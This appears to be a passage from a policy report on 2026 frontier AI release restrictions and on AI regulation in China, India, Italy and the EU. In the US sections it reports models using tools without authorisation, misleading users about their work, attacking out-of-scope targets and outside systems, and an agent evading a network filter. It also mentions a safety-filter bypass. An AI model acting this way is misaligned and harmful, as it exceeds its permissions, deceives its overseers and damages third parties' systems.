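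There is less evidence that this is a settled system. It comes mainly from two launches within a month, both involving fears about hacking, and one of the companies, Anthropic, was already in a bitter dispute with the government. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described an "ad hoc regulatory environment", which may be a more accurate term for that summer.

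The arrangement also lacks the main benefit of a licence, which is certainty for its holder. A drug company can sell an approved medicine until the regulator finds a legal ground to withdraw it. If the person close to Anthropic was right, officials approved Fable 5 and then forced it off the market three days after launch. Developers therefore face the delay of licensing without gaining much certainty. Conner's main fear is favouritism. He imagines a president who treats his own party's national committee, but not the other party's, as a trusted partner before an election, or who holds back one company's model while a rival in which his family has invested sells its own. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that nobody could tell while the framework is unpublished.

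Few of these critics oppose all government power. Transformer accepts that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, and De Mooy calls security review before release reasonable in principle. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Several bills before Congress address parts of this.

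The Atlantic Council's essay would allow an emergency order against a model already on sale only if officials made a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which would have to reach congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The June directive lasted 18 days, so it would have met the 30-day limit. It would probably have failed on the finding, because the letter gave no reasons and Anthropic says it received the evidence orally. But requiring ongoing harm would also stop officials from acting on a serious weakness that nobody had yet exploited, such as the one feared in Fable 5.

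## How did developers release their strongest models in 2026?

The Commerce Department's shutdown of Fable 5 in June was unusual. Developers released most of their strongest 2026 models to all customers on the day they announced them. They withheld particular functions, mainly hacking, more often than whole models. A few models went to selected partners first, and one never reached customers.

The table lists 12 launches and planned launches between April and November. A model that only subscribers can use still counts as generally available.

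| Model | Announced | Who got it first | General availability | Days between | Who asked for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Early April | Selected government and technology partners | None, but Fable 5 followed on 9 June | About 60, counting to Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | Everyone | 9 June; offline from 12 June to 1 July | 0 | Commerce Department (the shutdown) |
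| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 26 June | Partners that officials approved | 9 July | 13 | US government |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Late July | Everyone | Same day | 0 | No known limit |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 10 August | Everyone, as open weights | Same day | 0 | No known limit |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August | Everyone | Same day | 0 | No known limit |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Selected organisations | By 11 September, without the strongest hacking functions | 8 at most | OpenAI |
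| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | Selected users | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Planned for October | No customers | None | Does not apply | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | Late October | All paying users | Same day | 0 | No known limit |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | Everyone (Fable); vetted organisations (Mythos) | Same day, Fable only | 0 | Anthropic |
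| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | All paying users | Same day | 0 | No known limit |

Seven of the 12 models reached all customers on the day they were announced, including Fable 5, which was later shut down. Muse Glimmer is the only one its developer cannot withdraw, because Meta published the weights, as Hindustan Times reported in August.

The column of days doesn't count any wait before the announcement. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. That is four months, twice what the table shows. Officials may also have privately examined some of the models listed at zero days for weeks before launch, and these dates would not reflect a confidential review.

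A single launch date can also cover features at different stages of release. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) sorts OpenAI's 3 September launch into features that were generally available, in a limited rollout, off until users switched them on, or only announced.

### Partners first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April through its Project Glasswing programme. The partners were companies that maintain critical infrastructure, according to the timeline in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, and Anthropic wanted them to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

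Such a head start is useful only if the partners can finish their repairs before someone else releases an equally capable model. Fable 5 arrived about nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and there is a lot to repair. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a scale Amodei considers representative of what AI tools are uncovering across the industry. A small hospital that was not a partner benefited only if a partner had repaired software the hospital also used.

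By November Anthropic had turned partner access into a permanent product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing legitimate work in cybersecurity or biology can apply through verification programmes for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Previously, Anthropic invited organisations, and they were waiting for a general release of Mythos, but none is now planned.

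Releasing Fable and Mythos separately is only as safe as the filters on Fable, the public version, because the two share the same weights. A customer who gets past those filters has something close to Mythos, whether or not the vetting programme approved them. Amazon's researchers had found such a bypass in Fable 5.

At first, the companies chose their partners themselves. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says this covered the partner lists of both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House called participation voluntary. Two unnamed people are thin evidence for such a large claim, but it is compatible with the White House's account,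 since a company can volunteer for a programme in which officials choose the partners. OpenAI had already gone through a very similar process with GPT-5.6.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, to a small group of partners, and on 9 July it released them to the public. The 13-day limited release is the best-documented case of the US government restricting a launch it had no legal power to stop.

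Sam Altman told his staff shortly before the preview that the government had "asked" OpenAI to start with a small group, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises a report by The Information. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. During the preview, officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Altman hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later if everything went smoothly.

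After OpenAI shared its plan with senior officials, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. OpenAI had been cooperating with the government but still could not be sure whose approval it needed, whereas a licensing law specifies which office can give approval.

Altman objected mildly. He told staff that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model", and that it would work with officials and the rest of the industry on something more sustainable. The company complied, and the public release came at roughly the time he had hoped.

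The executive order of 2 June was probably the background to the request, but it did not mention approving each customer. Officials had until August to write the framework for the order's voluntary reviews, so in June they were negotiating a procedure they had not yet written down.

OpenAI could legally have refused. But Lutnick had signed the directive against Anthropic that same month, so a call from him would have reminded any chief executive that refusing could have consequences. The 13-day delay was bearable because it took up about a quarter of the roughly seven weeks that a model typically stays the best, and because OpenAI's main rival was in worse trouble. Fable 5 came back on 1 July and GPT-5.6 reached the public eight days later, so for a short time officials in effect set the launch dates of both leading American developers.

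The preview's effect on safety is much less clear. OpenAI may have used the 13 days to fix weaknesses that partners found, and the partners may have used them to strengthen their own defences. Altman's account covers who would get access and when, but not what anyone learned.

### Three causes of restricted access

Developers restrict access because they have identified risks themselves, because a government asks them to, or because they lack computing capacity or want to manage demand. The evidence for each reason varies a lot between models.

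#### The developer's own findings

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced in late September that it would not. It had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, and this persistence was part of the problem. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the model tried during testing to use a tool or service without proper authorisation. It was also more prone to mislead users about what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its permissions.

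OpenAI's explanation is more believable because the company gave up a planned launch, although it can still train later models from the same base. Outside pressure was also strong at the time. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September, the same day that Transluce, a research group, described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce did not confidently blame OpenAI, but thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. The safety findings seem to be a sufficient reason for holding the model back, but they may not have been the only reason.

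OpenAI replaced the model 50 days later with GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the new model had stronger safeguards and went to paying customers immediately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) adds that OpenAI expected the stricter hacking filters to interfere with some legitimate security research. Such interference would not show that the filters stop skilled attackers.

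The limits on the first Astra in September were also based on OpenAI's own assessment. On 1 September the company rated GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model for hacking, the higher of two levels in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the start of a gradual launch two days later. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group.

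Outside testers partly confirmed the concern. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. It found that Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported. According to Origo, OpenAI emphasises in its documents that Astra respected more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two accounts can both be right, since a model can improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. The institute's result is more relevant to a decision about hacking functions.

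The Critical rating did not keep models from the public for long. About eight weeks after Astra received it, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to all paying users and developers on the same day. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra meets the same threshold, keeps the protections built for Astra and costs $1 per million tokens of input (a token is a short chunk of text). OpenAI claims that Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Perhaps the protections had been shown to work by then, or perhaps a rating that seemed exceptional in September had become routine by October, when cheap models received it too. A published count of how often people bypassed the protections could distinguish between these explanations.

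According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It was the company's first public model with a "High" rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded to the rating with wider monitoring and stricter filters, and opened the model to customers on the day it announced it.

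#### A government request

The evidence for a government request is strong for GPT-5.6, moderate for the partner lists, and overwhelming for the Fable 5 shutdown, where Anthropic received a written directive. For the other models in the table, the known reasons come from the developers. The government may have made requests that neither side disclosed, since the rules for voluntary review are secret.

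Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks. The Decoder traces the government's interest to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's caution therefore probably helped bring about the later interventions, including the one against its own product. Other developers may have concluded that it is unwise to describe a model's dangers too vividly, but there is no direct evidence that any did.

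#### Capacity and price

Computing capacity limited use of the strongest models, but the documented limits came after launch. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers. Existing subscribers kept their access. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic planned to let subscribers use only half of their allowance on it and to charge for anything beyond that. After complaints, the company extended full access until 12 July.

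These limits affected how much people could use a model, or whether new customers could join. No company's statement gives capacity as the reason for a partners-only stage in any of the 12 launches. But Astra's gradual rollout would have reduced the load on OpenAI's computers whether or not that was the purpose, so capacity may have influenced more launches than the companies said.

Gemini 4 Argon is the hardest release to classify because risk, an official request or a shortage of computing power could each explain its restricted access. Google announced it on those terms on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). The restriction did not slow the whole product line. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source because it reposts a news article, reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October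 and 18 November.

### Pauses from July to September

Developers also paused training and testing after a series of incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems. The pauses affect later releases more than current ones. OpenAI disclosed the first incident on 21 July, an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July after reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Meta and Google later disclosed incidents too, according to KTVU's list.

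*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause was narrower than the headline suggests. Axios reported that, for two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, a stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, and about two weeks after the slowdown was announced, it launched Astra, a major new model.

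In a post on its alignment and security work on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted hacking tests by outside firms and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The next day it released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. At both companies, the pauses made the development of future models safer or slower, while finished models went on sale as usual.

OpenAI's September pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and would also pause running them with tools such as a web browser. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. By 17 November, Bloomberg reported, OpenAI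 had only recently resumed training, after cutting the models off from the internet. The pause therefore lasted under eight weeks, which Bloomberg calls brief.

Both chief executives wanted a slowdown that included their rivals. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that he wanted to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. That month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing model improvement so that safety work could keep up.

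### The announcements of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several steps the company had taken on its own. The best known is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The delay concerns a model that does not exist yet, though some headlines, such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), were easy to misread. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that the delay does not affect the models already on sale.

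Amodei said the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment (getting the model to behave as people intend). He said no particular incident had prompted it. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, many from the teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

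Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. This matters more for customers than the training delay does, but Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it loses little until its next model is ready. It loses more if rivals pull ahead in the meantime, and they may be doing so. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at about a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity.

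The blog Tech Trenches is sceptical of the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay in its October prospectus, which said that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights. The blog still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

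The delay is probably real, but its size is unverified. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could confirm the dates if the company let them publish. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the measures as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them.

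OpenAI also published a statement on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, but announced no new delay. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards, and as a first step it decided to publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

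Such openness usually raises the risk of disaster in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The figures would help if they were tied to an agreed limit, as OpenAI proposes, but on their own they could make the race tighter.

### Why the shorter waits are hard to interpret

Customers waited about 60 days for a public model after Mythos Preview, 13 days for GPT-5.6, at most eight for GPT-6 Astra and none for GPT-6.2 Astra. Safeguards may have improved enough to make waiting unnecessary, but officials may also have become quicker or moved their checks to before the announcement, and competition had intensified. All of these could have changed between April and November, and four launches are too few to separate their effects.

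There is also no comparison group. Officials and developers restricted the models whose hacking abilities worried them most, so restricted models would differ from the others even if the restrictions had no effect. Grok 4.6 is the closest thing to a control. It went on sale without any known government limit, and xAI claimed it matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in intelligence, according to 9to5Mac. But general intelligence is a poor guide to hacking ability, and officials may have examined Grok privately.

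Companies' motives are also hard to determine. The blogger thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. A company can have several reasons to hold back a model at once, such as a real danger, a call from an official and a shortage of chips, and its announcement will usually mention the danger.

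If outsiders knew when the government first received each model and when its developer considered it ready to sell, they could at least measure how long each review delayed the launch. Those two dates would be more informative than any statement of motive.

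## What happened in China, India and Europe, where rules were softened, withdrawn or phased in?

Other governments put more of their rules in writing than the United States did, then mostly retreated from their first versions. China is a partial exception. It narrowed its rules on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or other content) before they took effect, but its officials then created a review that most public chatbots must pass before launch.

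### China's draft and its final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated them as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The final rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August and were milder on almost every point.

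| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China; work that never reaches the public is exempt |
| Who must pass a security assessment and file | Every provider, before launch | Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
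| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate |
| Forbidden output | Providers retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Providers stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Penalty where no other law sets one | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension in serious cases | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension in serious cases |

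No chatbot of the time could have met the accuracy rule, because they all made things up. The change also suited Beijing's economic priorities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2022 to early 2025 as a "Catch-Up Era", in which Beijing loosened restrictions to revive growth.

The final text also dropped the words requiring an assessment before launch. It refers instead to 2022 filing rules for recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see in an app. Those rules give a company 10 working days after launch to file. Anyone who read only the regulations would have expected that companies only have to notify.

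### How a Chinese service gets its number

In practice, officials were stricter. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous study for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If the public will use the product, the company also files the model. It submits its own safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
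3. It gives the provincial regulator accounts on the unreleased service, so that officials, or agencies working for them, can test the model.
4. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
5. The regulator adds the service to a public list, and the company shows the model's name and filing number in its product.

The lawyers disagreed about some details, such as whether provincial officials test models themselves or pass the papers to Beijing. A developer whose app calls a model that someone else has filed only has to register with the local regulator.

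Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many firms merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators treated registration as licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots in 2024, because officials saw the model before release and could keep it off the market.

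Chinese regulators rarely had to reject a model, because a company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again. The regulator publishes only the successes, so outsiders can't count the models whose developers gave up. In May 2024 the news site 36Kr found that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had been filed with the regulator. Sixty of the 305 came from research institutes that may never have intended to release them. If none of those 60 were filed, the share among the rest was about 56%.

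Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the queue at first kept some companies waiting several months for a decision and led others to turn from generative AI to industrial uses. He thinks enforcement has since become smoother because regulators learned the technology through years of meetings with companies. Beijing officials assigned staff to guide applicants individually and said in February 2026 that the average filing took two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

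Two months is still longer than the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays the best. Chinese firms can lose less time by launching abroad while they wait, as Bit Wise suggests some might. They can also save time after an important update, because the national safety standard calls for them to reassess the model in-house, which is quicker than going back to the regulator.

The list grew from 302 services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, to 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. That works out at about 37 new filings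 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The figures count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

Regulators also remove products that launched without filing. A national campaign in 2025 began by targeting unfiled models, and Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that local penalties that year mostly concerned content and missing filings. In the first phase of a similar campaign in 2026, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is more than ten times the number of filed services, which suggests that many small products launch without filing and risk removal.

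### What the tests look for

A national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out what a model must do to pass. According to the translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), it lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the other 14 cover risks such as those to trade secrets and privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive uses like medicine.

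The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be free of them. It also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse. The second set is there to prevent a model from passing by refusing everything. That set includes questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model has to discuss these subjects acceptably. The company also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

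DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when companies are competing so hard and updating models so often. Even full enforcement would leave a large gap, because the standard's 31 risks don't explicitly include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Larch, the hypothetical model that breaks into computer systems, could probably pass if it gave acceptable answers to political questions.

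### Open weights and the export rules of October 2026

Filing covers services to the public, so on a plain reading a company that only uploads a model's weights does not have to file. Whoever offers the model to Chinese users must file. Sabio (2026) says in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign firms, that anyone who fine-tunes a model or runs their own copy needs a full filing.

Beijing had other ways to stop open releases and chose not to use them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open releases win Chinese firms attention and customers abroad. Dissidents would struggle to exploit the models, because the strongest need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity and the state watches the platforms where the results would spread. Officials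 may also expect problems to appear in America first, since Chinese models are roughly six months behind, though they have less reason to expect this as the gap closes.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's repealed reporting rule. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs, and the government promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences,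 for open-source AI.

The ministries consulted on the draft until 15 November but required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

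Developers became more cautious that autumn. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot made similar cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship without publishing the weights. The proposed export ban is a likely cause, but not the only one. Z.AI had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model before publishing it in August, two months before the draft. Alibaba had also kept its best model closed earlier in the year, which Webster thinks was probably for business reasons, before returning to open releases.

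### India's two weeks of permission

India's requirement went further than China's on paper, but the government dropped it almost at once. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent internet platforms an advisory. Under it, they would need the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-testing" or unreliable AI model, and would have to label the model's output as possibly wrong. They had 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

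The advisory came weeks before a general election, after a row over Google's chatbot Gemini, which had given an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Technology founders and investors protested that a permission rule would favour large firms. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the advisory applied only to big platforms and not to start-ups, although its text made no such distinction.

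A new text replaced the advisory on 15 March. It dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labels. The ministry still told platforms to stop their AI from threatening the electoral process, which had probably been the main concern from the start.

The first version had a weak legal basis. The ministry relied on rules about the care that platforms must take over users' content, and no statute gave it the power to license models. The rule named no office to receive applications and set no test for reliability. Since every language model is unreliable to some degree, the rule covered all of them if read literally. A company that ignored it would mainly have risked losing its legal protection for what users post, and it would have had a good argument in court.

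### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a binding law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. The order did not mention withdrawing ChatGPT, but OpenAI blocked Italian users because it could not run the service without their data. Anthropic later switched off Fable 5 for everyone for a similar reason: it could not check users' nationality.

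In April the Garante published its conditions. OpenAI had to explain its data use, choose a proper legal basis for it, let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. It also had to plan a stronger age check and run an information campaign. ChatGPT came back on 28 April with a new privacy notice, an objection form and an age question. The underlying model had not changed, and nobody had tested it for dangerous capabilities, because the Garante had no reason under privacy law to ask for such tests.

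In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15m and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The earlier temporary order had taken effect in a day and changed the product, whereas the fine took 20 months to impose. In January 2025 the Garante used the same kind of temporary order against DeepSeek's chatbot.

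### European duties without approval

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of Biden's threshold and, by Belfield's estimate, half of what GPT-4's training took.

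A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed the threshold or will do so, which can be before training ends. The developer may then launch the model without waiting for a reply, but must test it by attacking it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model's risks at around the time of launch. These companies already published frameworks and system cards, but now an official with legal powers reads them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act,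 so it must show its compliance another way.

For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone over these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, whereas the British testers see models only by agreement. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, so an order to withdraw a model is probably the more serious threat to a large developer.

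Few enforcement cases could have finished in four months. A case starts with requests for information, which outsiders do not normally see, and the company has a right to reply before any fine. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms, when it opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

### Late arrivals in Europe

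Several companies have launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, or left parts of them out.

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July. Ireland's privacy regulator had said in June that Google had not given it enough information.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its models that handle images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 then denied rights in those models to people and companies based in the EU.
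- Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features and cited the Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open up to competitors. They reached American iPhones in October 2024 and iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025.
- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU at the end of February 2025.

All four delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so those duties cannot have directly caused the delays, although companies may have been preparing to meet them. Regulators and companies mostly cited privacy and competition laws. The link between regulation and delay is strong for Bard, because a regulator confirmed that it had asked for information and not received it.

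The other cases are more doubtful. Sora was also late in Britain, which is outside the EU but has similar privacy law, and OpenAI was so short of capacity on launch day that it suspended new sign-ups. Apple Intelligence at first worked only in American English, so part of the European wait was the time Apple needed to add other languages. Apple and Meta were also campaigning against the laws they blamed, and withholding a product can lead voters to complain to their governments. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and America on the same day, five days after the AI Act's duties began. Regulation seems to explain delays of weeks or months for products that depend on personal data or on control of a phone, but it explains much less about when a new chatbot model reaches Europe.

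### What each regime could stop

| Regime | What officials could stop | When | What releases looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, filing | A public service whose answers they disliked | Before launch | A wait of about two months by 2026; uploading weights needed no filing |
| China, export draft | Transfer of the strongest models abroad | Before export | Registration from October 2026; automatic licences promised for open-source AI |
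| India, 1 to 15 March 2024 | In theory, any unreliable model | Before launch | Launches went on, with warning labels |
| Italy, 2023 | The use of Italians' data | After launch | Four weeks offline, then the same model with new notices |
| EU, AI Act | A model that breaks the Act, since August 2026 | After launch | Often the same day as America; some products months late |

Apple Intelligence allows a rough comparison because it was subject to several regimes. Europeans waited about five months longer than Americans. In China, Apple was still adding tablets and laptops to its filing in November 2026, two years after the American launch, as a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) shows. Sabio warns foreign firms that the filing can determine where they host a model and which Chinese company operates it, and some discover too late that their overseas model cannot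 qualify. A Chinese company would not face most of these problems, so Apple's wait is better evidence of how the filing requirement affects foreign firms than of how it affects domestic ones.

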